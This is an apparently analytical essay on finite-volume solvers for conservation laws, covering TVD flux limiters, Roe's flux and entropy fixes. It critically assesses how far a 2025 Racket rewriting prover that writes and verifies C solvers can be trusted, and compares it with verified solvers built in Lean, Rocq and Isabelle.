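This sum is the total variation (TV). A scheme is total variation diminishing (TVD) if TV never increases from one step to the next. In the example above, TV starts at 1. If the values beyond the four cells continue unchanged, one Lax-Wendroff step gives 0, −1/8, 5/8, 1 and raises TV to 1.25. A new ripple always adds to the sum.

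Peter Sweby, whose doctoral work Roe helped supervise, found bounds on φ that guarantee the TVD property. In the form that Gorard and Hakim use, which also ensures second-order accuracy in smooth regions, they are:

```
φ(r) = 0             for r < 0
r <= φ(r) <= 2r      for 0 <= r <= 1/2
r <= φ(r) <= 1       for 1/2 <= r <= 1
1 <= φ(r) <= r       for 1 <= r <= 2
1 <= φ(r) <= 2       for r > 2
```

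At r = 1 the bounds meet, so φ must equal 1 there. Gorard and Hakim's system includes four standard limiters, all of which stay within the bounds:

| Slope ratio r | Sweby's bounds | minmod | van Leer | monotonized-centered | superbee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
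| 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

Minmod follows the lower bound and blurs edges the most. Superbee follows the upper bound and keeps them sharpest.

The theory behind Sweby's bounds is for a single conserved quantity. For systems such as the gas equations, programmers apply a limiter to each quantity or each wave, which Toro describes as an empirical extension that is satisfactory in practice. A proof that a limiter satisfies the bounds therefore guarantees less about a gas solver than about a smoke solver.

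### A solver that conserves everything and is still wrong

A solver can have all of these properties and still give the wrong answer. The standard example uses Burgers' equation:

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = 0

It resembles the equation for drifting smoke, except that each value of u travels at speed u. If u is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, the two sides collide and form a stationary shock. If the signs are reversed, the sides move apart and the solution between them spreads out in a fan, u = x/t, where x is measured from the original jump.

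Now apply Roe's flux to the spreading case. For Burgers' equation the matrix A is a single number, the average of u on the two sides. At the jump it is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, so the smoothing term disappears and

```
F = 1/2 * (1/2 + 1/2) - 1/2 * 0 * 2 = 1/2
```

At every other boundary both neighbours hold the same value, −1 or +1, and the flux is again 1/2. Each cell gains exactly what it loses, so the jump stays in place for the whole run while the true solution spreads.

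Lax-Friedrichs does better. If the time step is half the cell width, the Courant number is one half and the flux at the jump is 1/2 − 1·2 = −3/2. The left cell then becomes −1 − ½(−3/2 − 1/2) = 0, and so does the right cell. The scheme spreads the jump too much, since the exact averages after one step are −3/4 and +3/4, but it changes both values in the right direction, and the error shrinks with the cell size.

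The frozen jump passes every test so far: its one wave speed is real, the Courant number is one half, the total of u is exactly right, and TV stays at 2. A limiter doesn't help, because next to the jump it falls back on the same first-order flux. Smaller cells don't help either, because at time 1 the area between the computed and true solutions is 1 on any grid. Coarse and fine runs would agree perfectly, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

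A test could also easily miss the fault, because Roe's flux produces the correct fan if one cell with the value 0 lies between the two sides. The jump freezes completely only when its two sides meet at a cell boundary and their average speed is exactly zero, although less symmetrical data can leave a smaller false jump.

The frozen jump is a genuine weak solution, because as much flows into it as out of it. As Pelanti, Quartapelle and Vigevano, in *A review of entropy fixes as applied to Roe’s linearization*, explain, a conservation law can have several weak solutions from the same starting data, and it takes an additional rule, the entropy condition, to pick out the physical one. Stanford University's *Numerical Methods for Compressible Flows* gives a version that is easy to picture: information must run into a jump from both sides. For Burgers' equation, this means that a jump moving at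 speed s needs

u_L > s > u_R

The colliding case satisfies this, since 1 > 0 > −1. In the spreading case, information leaves the jump on both sides, so the jump can't be physical.

The name comes from gas dynamics, where a shock can raise the entropy of the gas but never lower it. Burgers' equation has a similar quantity, E = u²/2, which can be treated as a kind of energy with a flux of u³/3. In the spreading case, E flows away from the jump at a rate of 1/3 on each side, so the jump would have to create E at a rate of 2/3 to stay frozen. With a little viscosity in the equation, as in any real fluid, a jump can only use up E. The physical solution is the one that remains as the viscosity shrinks to zero.

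Programmers deal with this by adding an entropy fix, which stops the smoothing in Roe's flux from vanishing where a fan spreads in both directions. For a single equation, the fix replaces |a| in the smoothing term, where a is the average speed, with a larger number q. Ami Harten and James Hyman proposed two versions. Both start from δ, the larger of the gaps between the average speed and the speeds at the two edges of the fan, which is 1 here. When |a| is less than δ, the simpler version sets q = δ and the other sets q = (a²/δ + δ)/2. With the same time step as before, the results after one step are:

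| Method | Flux at the jump | Left cell | Right cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Roe | 1/2 | −1 | +1 |
| Roe, q = δ | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Roe, q = (a²/δ + δ)/2 | 0 | −3/4 | +3/4 |
| Lax-Friedrichs | −3/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact solution | 0 | −3/4 | +3/4 |

The two cells add up to zero in every row, so a proof of conservation could not tell these methods apart.

Entropy fixes can introduce errors. Pelanti and colleagues show that the simpler Harten-Hyman version can add an error when it acts on a fan that moves entirely in one direction, which plain Roe already handles correctly. Another fix, by Harten alone, requires the programmer to choose a constant, and it can smooth real shocks as well. *Large time step TVD schemes for hyperbolic conservation laws* (2015) reports that another remedy, varying the time step at random, leaves the false jump in place because a wave with zero speed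 doesn't move, however long the time step is.

Roe noted this problem in his original paper. It can also arise in a gas, wherever an expanding flow accelerates past the speed of sound, as it does in the engineer's tube. After the membrane bursts, one edge of the expansion moves left at 300 metres per second while the other moves right at about 50, so a plain Roe solver could leave a false jump near the middle of the tube. Experienced programmers know to guard against this. In the solver library Clawpack, the code for Burgers' equation applies the entropy fix by default.

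## How the founders' 2025 system writes solvers and proves properties of them

In March 2025, seventeen months before the company's launch, Gorard and Hakim published a system that takes an equation, writes a C program to solve it, and tries to prove that the method has several of the properties described above. It contains no language model, and a person types in the equation, so it corresponds to the symbolic half of the Lanyon agent.

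### Entering an equation

Users describe the equation in Racket, a programming language descended from Lisp. Racket puts the operator first, so au becomes `(* a u)` and ½u² becomes `(* 0.5 (* u u))`. It can also store an expression as a list of symbols without evaluating it. The system relies on this, since one part prints the list as C and another differentiates it.

Each equation is a short record. For the constant-temperature gas, which specialists call the isothermal Euler equations, the record contains roughly this, with `mom` for the momentum ρu:

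```
name         isothermal-euler
conserved    (rho  mom)
fluxes       (mom  (+ (/ (* mom mom) rho) (* rho (* v v))))
wave speeds  ((abs (- (/ mom rho) v))  (abs (+ (/ mom rho) v)))
parameters   v = 300
```

The two conserved quantities, their two fluxes and the two wave speeds are listed in the same order. The wave speeds follow from the fluxes, so the user doesn't strictly need to supply them, but the solver uses them to choose a safe time step and the prover can check them against the fluxes. A second record gives the simulation's number of cells, starting data, end time and Courant number.

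### From Racket to C

The translator works through an expression from the inside out. A number becomes a C number and a symbol becomes a variable. For a list, it converts each part, writes the operator between the parts and puts brackets around the result, so `(* 0.5 (* u u))` becomes `(0.5 * (u * u))`. The brackets keep the operations in their original order, which matters because every operation rounds and a different order can change the result.

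The generator then inserts these pieces into a template, a C program with gaps where the equation belongs. For Burgers' equation with the Lax-Friedrichs flux, the centre of the program looks something like this:

```
f_l = (0.5 * (u_l * u_l));
f_r = (0.5 * (u_r * u_r));
F   = 0.5 * (f_l + f_r) - 0.5 * (dx / dt) * (u_r - u_l);
```

The first two lines come from the user's record, and the third comes from the template and is the same for every equation. The prover works on the Racket expressions, not the finished C, so its results apply to the C program only if the translator and the template are correct.

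Users can choose the Lax-Friedrichs or Roe flux and add any of the four limiters or none, which gives ten possible solvers for a one-dimensional equation. In two dimensions the program uses Strang splitting, which advances the solution half a step along x, a full step along y, and another half step along x. The solver runs on its own or inside Gkeyll. *BEACONS* (Gorard, Hakim and Juno, 2026), which extends the system to neural networks, notes that Gkeyll's own code for parallel computing, grids and data files has no formal proof.

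### Proof by rewriting

The prover's one basic method is to apply a list of rewriting rules, such as "replace 1·x with x" and "replace 0 + x with x", to an expression and all its parts until no rule applies. The result is called a normal form. To prove that two expressions are equal, the prover reduces both and checks whether their normal forms match symbol for symbol. The sequence of rewrites is the proof. The system saves it as a small Racket program that anyone can run to check the proof.

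For example, `(+ 0 (* 1 u))` becomes `(+ 0 u)` and then `u`. Removing the zero first also gives `u`. A set of rules is confluent if it leads to the same normal form whatever order the rules are applied in, and strongly normalizing if it can never run forever. According to Gorard and colleagues, their rules have both properties, so the prover never loops forever or misses an equality because of the order in which it applied the rules. But neither property makes the rules true. A system whose only rule was "replace x + 1 with x" would have both.

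Commutativity, x + y = y + x, holds for ordinary numbers in computer arithmetic because rounding gives the same result in either order. But as an unrestricted rewriting rule, it would swap the same two terms back and forth forever. The usual remedy is to allow swaps in only one direction, for example by moving numbers in front of symbols, so that `(* u 2)` becomes `(* 2 u)` and never changes back.

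Associativity, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), is more dangerous because it is false on a computer. Gorard and Hakim's example uses 10³⁰:

```
(10^30 + (-10^30)) + 1  =  1
10^30 + ((-10^30) + 1)  =  0
```

In the second line, rounding removes the 1, as in the earlier sum with 10¹⁶. A prover that regrouped sums freely would treat the two lines as equal. Gorard and Hakim therefore aim to allow only rewrites that respect IEEE 754, the standard that defines rounded arithmetic on most computers.

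This restriction rules out a lot of school algebra, even (u + w) − w = u. So two expressions that the prover can't bring to the same form may still be equal as real-number formulas.

### Derivatives, eigenvalues and limits

Most of the properties depend on how the flux changes when the conserved quantities change, so the system also has rules for differentiation. The derivative of a constant is 0, the derivative of the variable is 1, and sums, products and quotients follow the textbook rules. These rules produce a formula that covers every value of u, whereas a numerical estimate would cover only the values tested.

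With two or more conserved quantities, the first derivatives form the flux Jacobian. The second derivatives of a single flux form another matrix, its Hessian. The system finds the eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix with the quadratic formula, where T is the sum of the diagonal entries and D is the determinant:

λ = (T ± √(T² − 4D)) / 2

The eigenvalues are real if T² − 4D is not negative. For the gas, T is 2u and D is u² − v², so T² − 4D is 4u² − 4(u² − v²) = 4v², which is never negative. A person sees this immediately, but the simplification relies on the two 4u² terms cancelling, and rounding can keep them from cancelling exactly. This may be one reason the gas equations were much harder for the system than the single equations.

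The prover combines these tools as follows:

| Calculation | Property |
| --- | --- |
| Eigenvalues of the flux Jacobian | Hyperbolicity, for Lax-Friedrichs solvers |
| Size of those eigenvalues, compared with the wave speeds in the record | CFL stability |
| Second derivative of the flux, or eigenvalues of its Hessian | Convexity, and through it local Lipschitz continuity |
| Eigenvalues of the Roe matrix | Hyperbolicity, for Roe solvers |
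| Jump in the flux, compared with the Roe matrix times the jump in U | Flux conservation |
| Limits of the limiter φ(r) | Second-order TVD property |
| φ(1/r), compared with φ(r)/r | Symmetry of the limiter |

Local Lipschitz continuity means that, within any bounded range of values, the flux changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in u. This rules out a flux that becomes infinitely steep. Every smooth convex function has this property, so proving convexity is enough to establish it. Convexity isn't necessary, though, since the flux u³/3 is locally Lipschitz everywhere but not convex for negative u.

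Limits describe how a limiter behaves where its formula can't be evaluated directly. For positive r, the van Leer limiter is 2r/(1 + r), which approaches 0 as r shrinks and 2 as r grows, both within Sweby's bounds. Symmetry means the limiter gives the same reconstructed slope whether one reads the cells from left to right or right to left. For example, van Leer's φ(3) is 1.5, and φ(3)/3 and φ(1/3) are both 0.5.

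### Burgers' equation by hand

The record for Burgers' equation has u as the conserved quantity, `(* 0.5 (* u u))` as the flux, `(abs u)` as the wave speed and no parameters. The product rule turns the derivative of the flux into a long expression, and rewriting shortens it:

```
(+ (* 0 (* u u)) (* 0.5 (+ (* 1 u) (* u 1))))   product rule, used twice
(+ 0 (* 0.5 (+ u u)))                           0*x -> 0,   1*x -> x
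(* 0.5 (* 2 u))                                 0+x -> x,   x+x -> 2*x
u                                               0.5*2 -> 1, 1*x -> x
```

The last line regroups three factors, which the prover can't do in general. Regrouping is harmless here because doubling and halving are exact in binary arithmetic, unless u is so large that doubling it overflows.

Three properties of the Lax-Friedrichs solver now follow quickly:

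- **Hyperbolicity.** The only wave speed is u, which is real if the starting data are real.
- **CFL stability.** The size of the derivative is `(abs u)`, the same as the wave speed in the record. If the user had typed half of that by mistake, the program would take time steps twice as long as it should. The prover would get two different normal forms and find no proof.
- **Local Lipschitz continuity.** The derivative of u is 1, which is positive, so the flux is convex.

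For the Roe solver, the matrix is the single number ½(u_L + u_R), which is real. Flux conservation then requires

½u_R² − ½u_L² = ½(u_L + u_R)(u_R − u_L)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives two terms with u_L·u_R, which cancel. The two sides are exactly equal for real numbers, but in rounded arithmetic they can differ in their last digits.

Both Roe properties also hold at the frozen jump from −1 to +1, because the matrix there is 0, which is a real number, and both sides of the equation are 0. In one of the later tests, Gorard and colleagues ran their verified Roe solver with u equal to 3 between x = 2 and x = 4, and −1 everywhere else. At x = 2 the true solution spreads into a fan that passes smoothly through zero. A plain Roe flux would hold the cell on the left at −1 and lower the cell on the right from 3 towards +1, where it would stay, leaving a false jump in the middle of the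 fan. An entropy fix would prevent this, but a solver can pass both Roe proofs without one.

### What the prover managed to prove

The prover produced full proofs for both solvers of the advection equation and both solvers of Burgers' equation. The table gives the number of steps in each proof, with the counts from *BEACONS* alongside:

| Equation and solver | Property | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, two dimensions |
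| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advection, Lax-Friedrichs | Hyperbolicity | 33 | 38 | 65 |
| | CFL stability | 45 | 50 | 89 |
| | Local Lipschitz continuity | 39 | 44 | 77 |
| Advection, Roe | Hyperbolicity | 55 | 60 | 109 |
| | Flux conservation | 92 | 97 | 183 |
| Burgers, Lax-Friedrichs | Hyperbolicity | 90 | 95 | 179 |
| | CFL stability | 116 | 121 | 231 |
| | Local Lipschitz continuity | 96 | 101 | 191 |
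| Burgers, Roe | Hyperbolicity | 120 | 125 | 239 |
| | Flux conservation | 188 | 193 | 375 |

The proofs have many more steps than the hand calculation because the prover records every small operation. Their length measures how much work the prover did and is a poor guide to how strong the result is. For the isothermal Euler equations, the longest proof took 1,558 steps. The longest proof overall took 4,171 steps and showed that one limiter is symmetric. A person can prove symmetry in a few lines, but most limiters combine several maximums and minimums, which a prover with simple rules presumably has to break down piece by piece.

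The system is about 15,000 lines of Racket, which is a lot of code to trust, but it works on each new equation without help. Boldo and her colleagues proved much more about their vibrating-string program, but they had to write the harder proofs themselves, and those proofs cover only that program.

For the isothermal Euler equations, the prover established some properties only under an extra condition and could not establish others. The full compressible Euler equations, which also track energy, are harder. According to Gorard and colleagues, the founders had no formally verified solver for them as of February 2026. Engineers need the energy equation to know how hot the gas gets in a rocket nozzle, so the lack of a verified solver affects the company's first markets.

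### A proof that needs positive density

The convexity of the gas equations' momentum flux is a good example of a conditional result. With m for the momentum ρu, this flux is m²/ρ + ρv², and its Hessian is

```
|  2m²/ρ³   -2m/ρ² |
| -2m/ρ²     2/ρ   |
```

The term ρv² has disappeared because it is linear in ρ, so its second derivatives are zero. The determinant is 4m²/ρ⁴ − 4m²/ρ⁴ = 0, which means that one eigenvalue is 0. The other is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries:

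2m²/ρ³ + 2/ρ = 2((ρu)² + ρ²)/ρ³

The flux is convex if this is not negative. The top of the fraction is a sum of squares, so the sign depends only on ρ³. With m = 2, a density of 1 gives 10 and a density of −1 gives −10. At zero density the expression has no value. (It also adds a squared momentum to a squared density, which have different units, so only its sign means anything.)

The user's record allows a negative density, so the prover can establish convexity only on the condition that the density ρ is positive. A real gas obviously meets this condition, but in a solver it has to hold in every cell at every time step, and the Lax-Wendroff method above turned zeros into negative values in a single step.

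For the plain Lax-Friedrichs solver, a short calculation removes the condition. Putting the flux into the finite volume update and collecting terms gives

```
new rho[i] = 1/2 * rho[i-1] * (1 + (dt/dx)*u[i-1])
           + 1/2 * rho[i+1] * (1 - (dt/dx)*u[i+1])
```

The CFL condition keeps the gas from crossing a whole cell in one step, so both brackets are positive. If all densities start positive, they therefore stay positive, ignoring rounding error. Adding this argument to the prover would make the conditional result unconditional for this solver.

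Roe's flux is less safe. Suppose two streams of gas with equal density ρ move apart, each at speed w. The simplified linear problem that Roe's method solves at their boundary has a density of ρ(1 − w/v) in the middle, where v is the speed of sound. This density is negative if w is greater than v. A program could instead check the density in every cell as it runs and stop if one turns negative. This guarantees only that the solver never continues with a negative density, which is weaker than "provably correct by construction" but probably more useful than having no solver.

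### Changes since the paper

In June 2025, the paper's public record listed only the original version of 18 March, which Gorard and Hakim had marked as prepared for submission to the ACM, a professional society for computing. The code has changed more. It is in gkylcas, a repository that the Gkeyll organisation listed as public on GitHub in July 2026. By then, 23 users had starred it and two had made their own copies, so it had probably received little outside scrutiny.

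Each one-dimensional proof in the table grew by five steps between the two papers. The founders therefore probably added something that all the proofs share, such as an extra check at the start, and did not change the individual arguments.

Each two-dimensional count is twice the one-dimensional count from 2026, minus 11. The simplest explanation is that every proof has 11 shared steps and then repeats the same argument for each direction. If so, the two-dimensional proofs contain no separate argument about Strang splitting, even though Gorard and colleagues describe them as including it. Splitting introduces an error when the motions along x and y affect each other, and checking each direction separately can't put a limit on that error.

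The founders' next step was to use the verified solvers to train neural networks and to prove properties of those networks as well. Newer solvers described as "end-to-end formally verified" include the advection-diffusion code on Lanyon AI's GitHub page and GeneralRelativisticMaxwell, cited by Fountoulakis and colleagues, which is for electric and magnetic fields in curved spacetime. Advection-diffusion and Maxwell's equations are both linear in their standard forms, so neither solver has to deal with the shocks that make gas equations hard.

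## How far the 2025 proofs can be trusted

Each proof from the 2025 system is a Racket program that repeats the rewriting step by step when run. Running it would expose a damaged file or a missing step, but not a false rule, because the saved proof applies the same rule again and gets the same answer. Gorard and Hakim published enough of their rules and criteria in *Shock with Confidence* for a reader to check some of them by hand. These checks reveal faults in two rewriting rules and in the test for flux limiters. They also show that there is a good reason for one missing proof, which the paper counts against the prover.

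The results for advection and Burgers' equation pass these tests as statements about exact arithmetic, but the claim that the prover's algebra also holds in a computer's rounded arithmetic fails them.

### What the proofs rest on

A user has to trust the code generator as well as the rules. If the generator dropped the brackets from a − (b − c), every proof would still pass, but the C program would compute a − b − c. For the values 5, 3 and 1, it would give 1 instead of 3.

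The proofs also rely on textbook theorems that the prover does not prove. For CFL stability, it shows only that the formula for the size of the flux's derivative matches the formula for the wave speed in the user's record. Concluding from this that the solver is stable requires a theorem of numerical analysis. The prover checks that theorem's conditions, but its programmers had to copy them correctly.

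In their 2026 paper, Gorard and colleagues write that the solver proofs "effectively guarantee" that the training data agree with the true solution "in the appropriate limit". This is reasonable for the Lax-Friedrichs flux with a single conserved quantity. Under the CFL condition, raising a value at one time step never lowers a value at the next, and schemes with this property converge to the physical solution by a textbook theorem. The frozen jump in Burgers' equation shows that no such theorem can hold for the plain Roe flux. Gorard and colleagues also list "thermodynamic consistency" among the properties that the 2025 certificates cover, but neither of the two Roe proofs rules out a jump that creates energy.

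### The small kernel of a proof assistant

Lean and Rocq also use rewriting rules, and far more of them, but each rule must itself be a theorem, and a small kernel checks every use of it. VIASM (2026), in its course notes, calls this the de Bruijn criterion. Only the kernel has to recheck the finished proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI model or search program that found it.

One of the Racket prover's rules replaces √(x·x) with x. In Lean, the corresponding theorem needs a condition:

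```
theorem root_of_square (x : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ x) : √(x * x) = x :=
  Real.sqrt_mul_self h
```

Without `(h : 0 ≤ x)`, the statement is false for x = −2, so no proof exists. Anyone applying the rule must first show that x isn't negative.

The flux conservation result for Burgers' equation, which took the Racket prover 188 steps, is a single line of algebra in Lean:

```
theorem burgers_roe (uL uR : ℝ) :
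    uR^2/2 - uL^2/2 = (uL + uR)/2 * (uR - uL) := by
  ring
```

This theorem is about real numbers and says so, with the symbol ℝ. It promises nothing about rounding.

The claim on Lean's website that its kernel guarantees "absolute correctness" is too strong after the kernel bugs of 2026. Still, trusting one small program that many people try to break is very different from trusting about 15,000 lines of Racket that few people have read. If the founders had the Racket program write out each rewrite as a step in Lean, it could still find proofs automatically, and Lean would reject any step that relied on a false rule.

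### Two rules that don't always hold

To differentiate a limiter, the prover first has to get rid of any minimums in it. It replaces min(x, y) with

½(x + y − |x − y|)

For exact numbers this is right. With 5 and 3 it gives ½(8 − 2) = 3. But with the number 10³⁰, which Gorard and Hakim themselves use to show why regrouping sums is dangerous, it fails:

```
10^30 + 1                 rounds to 10^30
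|10^30 - 1|               rounds to 10^30
0.5 * (10^30 - 10^30)  =  0
```

The minimum of 10³⁰ and 1 is 1, but the rewritten formula gives 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ is already large enough to cause this error. A limiter can receive such numbers because its input r is a ratio of two slopes, which becomes huge beside a nearly flat stretch. Minmod is min(r, 1) for positive r, so at r = 10¹⁶ the rewritten version would return 0, where Sweby's bounds require at least 1. If the second slope is exactly zero, r is infinite and the formula becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. A C program that calls the ordinary minimum function would get all these cases right, but the proof would then be about a slightly different function from the one in the program.

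This isn't a single slip in an otherwise strict system. Take the flux conservation identity for Burgers' equation, with u_L = 1 and u_R = 1.02, on a machine that keeps three digits. The left-hand side is

½ · 1.04 − ½ · 1 = 0.02

because 1.02² = 1.0404 rounds to 1.04. The right-hand side is

½ · 2.02 · 0.02 = 0.0202

The two sides also differ in 64-bit arithmetic, for instance when u_L = 1 and u_R = 1 + 2⁻²⁷. If every step of the 188-step proof were valid in 64-bit arithmetic, the two sides would always be equal there. So the proof must use at least one rule that holds only in exact arithmetic.

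Gorard and colleagues nevertheless repeat in 2026 that the prover permits only transformations that respect IEEE 754, and call these "strictly correctness-preserving". The evidence fits a weaker description, that the prover avoids some of the algebra that rounding breaks and proves facts about real numbers. Those proofs are still useful, but the effect of rounding needs a separate bound, like the one Boldo and her colleagues proved for their simulation of a vibrating string.

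The square-root rule is wrong even for exact numbers. The square root of (−2)·(−2) is 2, but the rule gives −2. In ordinary algebra, anything can be proved from 2 = −2. Dividing by 2 gives 1 = −1, and adding 1 to both sides gives 2 = 0, which makes every number equal zero. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the order of rewriting never matters. If it can act on numbers, multiplying first leads to √4, while applying the rule first leads to −2.

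The rule does no harm in its main use. The quadratic formula for eigenvalues contains ±√(T² − 4D), which for the constant-temperature gas is ±√(4v²). Taking the root as 2v or −2v gives the same pair of wave speeds, u + v and u − v, in a different order. The rule becomes risky when a formula uses only one root. For example, someone could correctly enter the wave speed for Burgers' equation as √(u·u), which is |u|. The rule would simplify this to u, which is negative whenever the flow runs to the left.

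### The test for limiters

Sweby's bounds restrict φ(r) at every value of r. The prover instead checks a short list of conditions. One is that φ is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points.

Superbee isn't concave. Its value is 1 at r = 0.5 and 2 at r = 2, so the straight line between those points reaches 1.5 at the midpoint, r = 1.25, where Superbee's value is only 1.25. Gorard and Hakim nevertheless report a proof that it passes.

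The likely reason is that superbee is made of straight pieces. The second derivative of a straight line is 0, which satisfies the usual test for concavity, so a prover that differentiates the formula twice detects no violation. The dip comes from the corner at r = 1, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1 and the second derivative doesn't exist.

The conclusion is true, since superbee does stay within Sweby's bounds. Sweby derived them in *High Resolution Schemes Using Flux Limiters for Hyperbolic Conservation Laws* (1984), whose class of limiters includes "a very compressive limiter due to Roe", which is superbee. But the prover reached this correct result by a faulty method, and a strict version of its test would have rejected a good limiter.

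Accepting a bad limiter is a worse error for a test. A limiter that equals 0 for negative r and 1 for all other r meets every condition on the list, including concavity, because its graph on r ≥ 0 is a horizontal line. But at r = ¼ it returns 1, where Sweby's bounds allow at most ½. In the earlier example, where four cells hold 0, 0, 1 and 1, r is 0 in the second cell, so this limiter returns 1 and leaves the Lax-Wendroff flux unlimited. The cell's new value again undershoots to −1/8.

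Requiring φ(0) = 0 as well would exclude that limiter but not, for example, min(3r, 1), which is also concave on r ≥ 0 and equals ¾ at r = ¼. For concave limiters, a sufficient list is this:

- φ(r) = 0 for r ≤ 0
- the slope just to the right of 0 is at most 2
- φ(1) = 1
- φ approaches a value between 1 and 2 as r grows

The rest follows from concavity. For instance, a concave curve that starts at 0 with a slope of at most 2 never rises above the line 2r. A limiter made of straight pieces, such as superbee, needs to be checked only at its own corners, at the corners of the bounds, and for large r.

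All four limiters in the 2025 system satisfy the bounds, so a user who picks one of them is safe. The weak test matters more for a product that is supposed to invent new algorithms, because an engineer using a limiter that no one has studied would have to rely on the prover.

### A missing proof that should be missing

The prover found no proof of flux conservation for the Roe solver of the constant-temperature gas equations. A numerical example shows that the property is false for the matrix Gorard and Hakim use, so no prover should find a proof. They instead treat the failure as a shortcoming of the prover.

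Their matrix is the plain average of the flux Jacobians in the two cells. Suppose the density is 1 on the left and 2 on the right, the velocity is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and the thermal speed v is 1. Density then jumps by 1 and momentum by 2. The momentum flux ρu² + ρv² is 1 on the left and 4 on the right, so it jumps by 3. The second row of each Jacobian is (v² − u², 2u), which gives:

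```
left cell      (1,   0)
right cell     (0,   2)
average        (0.5, 1)

0.5 * 1  +  1 * 2  =  2.5        but the flux jumps by 3
```

Roe's own average gives a velocity of √2/(1 + √2), or about 0.586, and the second row becomes (0.657, 1.172). Multiplying that row by the same jumps gives 0.657 + 2.343 = 3, the correct value.

The plain average works for advection and Burgers' equation because it gives the exact jump for any flux that is at most quadratic. The gas's momentum flux contains m²/ρ, which falls outside this class because it divides by the density. A solver that updates each cell by adding up waves would therefore gain momentum at a rate of 0.5 at this boundary. The averaged flux formula would prevent that gain, but a lone shock would still move incorrectly.

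The matrix has another defect. For its eigenvalues, the quantity under the square root works out to

4v² − (u_L − u_R)²

which is negative if the two velocities differ by more than twice the speed of sound. The waves then have no real speed, so a sound prover should also refuse to prove hyperbolicity for this matrix without a further condition. With Roe's average the quantity is always 4v².

This is the best argument for Lanyon's method in the 2025 work, though Gorard and Hakim don't present it that way. Two experts in simulation chose a plausible matrix, the prover couldn't establish the property, and the property was false. If the agent does withhold code whenever a proof fails, it would have withheld this solver. The prover would be more useful if it could also produce a counterexample, like the numbers above. Without one, a failed proof doesn't show whether the method is wrong or the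 prover is weak, and Gorard and Hakim drew the wrong conclusion.

### What the founders can say in reply

Gorard and Hakim call the 2025 system a proof of concept, and these faults are ordinary for one. None is hard to repair. The square-root rule needs either a condition or |x| in place of x, the limiter test needs a better list, and the gas solver needs Roe's average. The rule for minimums can stay if the founders describe the results as theorems about exact arithmetic.

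The company has also had money and time since then to build a better prover, so the faults aren't direct evidence about its product. They do show that saved certificates aren't enough on their own, because a flawed certificate can run to the end without an error, just as a good one does. To judge a Lanyon proof, a customer would also need the list of rules and the exact statement the prover established.

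### Solvers verified in proof assistants

Other researchers have used Rocq, Isabelle (another long-established proof assistant) and Lean to prove properties of solvers. Their theorems are generally stronger than those of the 2025 system, but they cover simpler equations.

The proof by Boldo and her colleagues is still among the most complete. Much of the later work deals with ordinary differential equations (ODEs), in which quantities change only over time. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) mentions verified versions of two families of methods, Runge-Kutta and set-based Euler. A set-based method computes a range that is certain to contain the answer. For the equation u′ = −u with u = 1 at the start, an ordinary Euler step of length 0.1 gives 0.9. The step's error is 0.005 times a value of u during the step, and u stays between 0.9 and 1, so the true answer, about 0.9048,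 must lie between 0.9045 and 0.905. A program also has to round the lower end down and the upper end up.

Fabian Immler verified a solver of this kind in Isabelle and applied it to the Lorenz equations, three nonlinear ODEs known for their chaotic solutions. According to Mehta (2026), in *Verified Numerics to Solve Differential Equations*, about half of the original pen-and-paper proof about these equations was classical analysis, needed where numerical methods fail. A verified solver alone therefore could not have settled the whole problem.

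Mohit Tekriwal and colleagues have concentrated on convergence. Many simulations solve a large system of linear equations at each time step by repeatedly improving a guess. The team used Rocq to prove when these guesses approach the solution. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) reports that the team tried the theorem on a one-dimensional model of heat spreading along a rod, and that nonlinear or higher-dimensional systems will need much more mathematics.

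A related project extends the proof to the program itself. Omohundro (2024), in *Formal Verification in Scientific Computing*, circulated an abstract of work by Tekriwal, Andrew Appel and others that proves the output of a C program is within a stated distance of the true solution of an ordinary differential equation. The proof combines numerical analysis, rounding bounds and a formal definition of what C code means. According to the abstract, worst-case bounds are often too cautious to be useful in practice. Jeannin and Duraisamy (2024), in *Foundational Approaches for End-to-end Formal Verification of Computational Physics*, therefore set out to find tighter, probabilistic bounds and to extend the chain of proof from the written equation to the executable file.

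Mehta's own work, in Lean, leaves the solver out altogether. His example is the logistic equation, which describes growth that levels off:

f′ = f(1 − f), with f(0) = 0.5

A program written in Julia computes a polynomial of degree 21 that nearly solves the equation, along with several numbers that measure how close it comes. Lean then checks a few inequalities between those numbers. If they hold, a classical theorem guarantees a true solution close to the polynomial, in this case within 0.0143 for all t from −2.5 to 2.5. Readers don't have to trust the Julia program, because wrong numbers would fail the inequalities. The bound is moderately cautious. At t = 2.5 the polynomial gives 0.9262 and the exact solution is 0.9241, so the error there is about 0.002.

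The work also revealed a problem in the informal mathematics. The notes Mehta followed left out the details of one estimate. Making it rigorous produced a number so large that the inequalities no longer had a solution, so he had to use more terms. The example takes fewer than 400 lines. Lean took hours to check the first version and now takes two minutes. Mehta calls the example a toy problem because the logistic equation has an exact solution, and he lists "certain PDEs" as a next step.

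The table compares what these theorems cover with the 2025 system's results for Burgers' equation:

| Work | Equation | Error of the method | Rounding | Program code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boldo and colleagues, Rocq | Vibrating string, a linear PDE | Bounded | Bounded | C source |
| Immler, Isabelle | Lorenz, three nonlinear ODEs | Bounded | Bounded | Verified algorithm, not C |
| Tekriwal and others, Rocq, as Omohundro reports | ODEs | Bounded | Bounded | C source |
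| Mehta, Lean | Logistic, one nonlinear ODE | Bounded | Not needed, since Lean checks the answer itself | None |
| Gorard and Hakim, Racket | Burgers, a nonlinear PDE with shocks | No bound, only selected properties | No bound | Generated C, outside the proofs |

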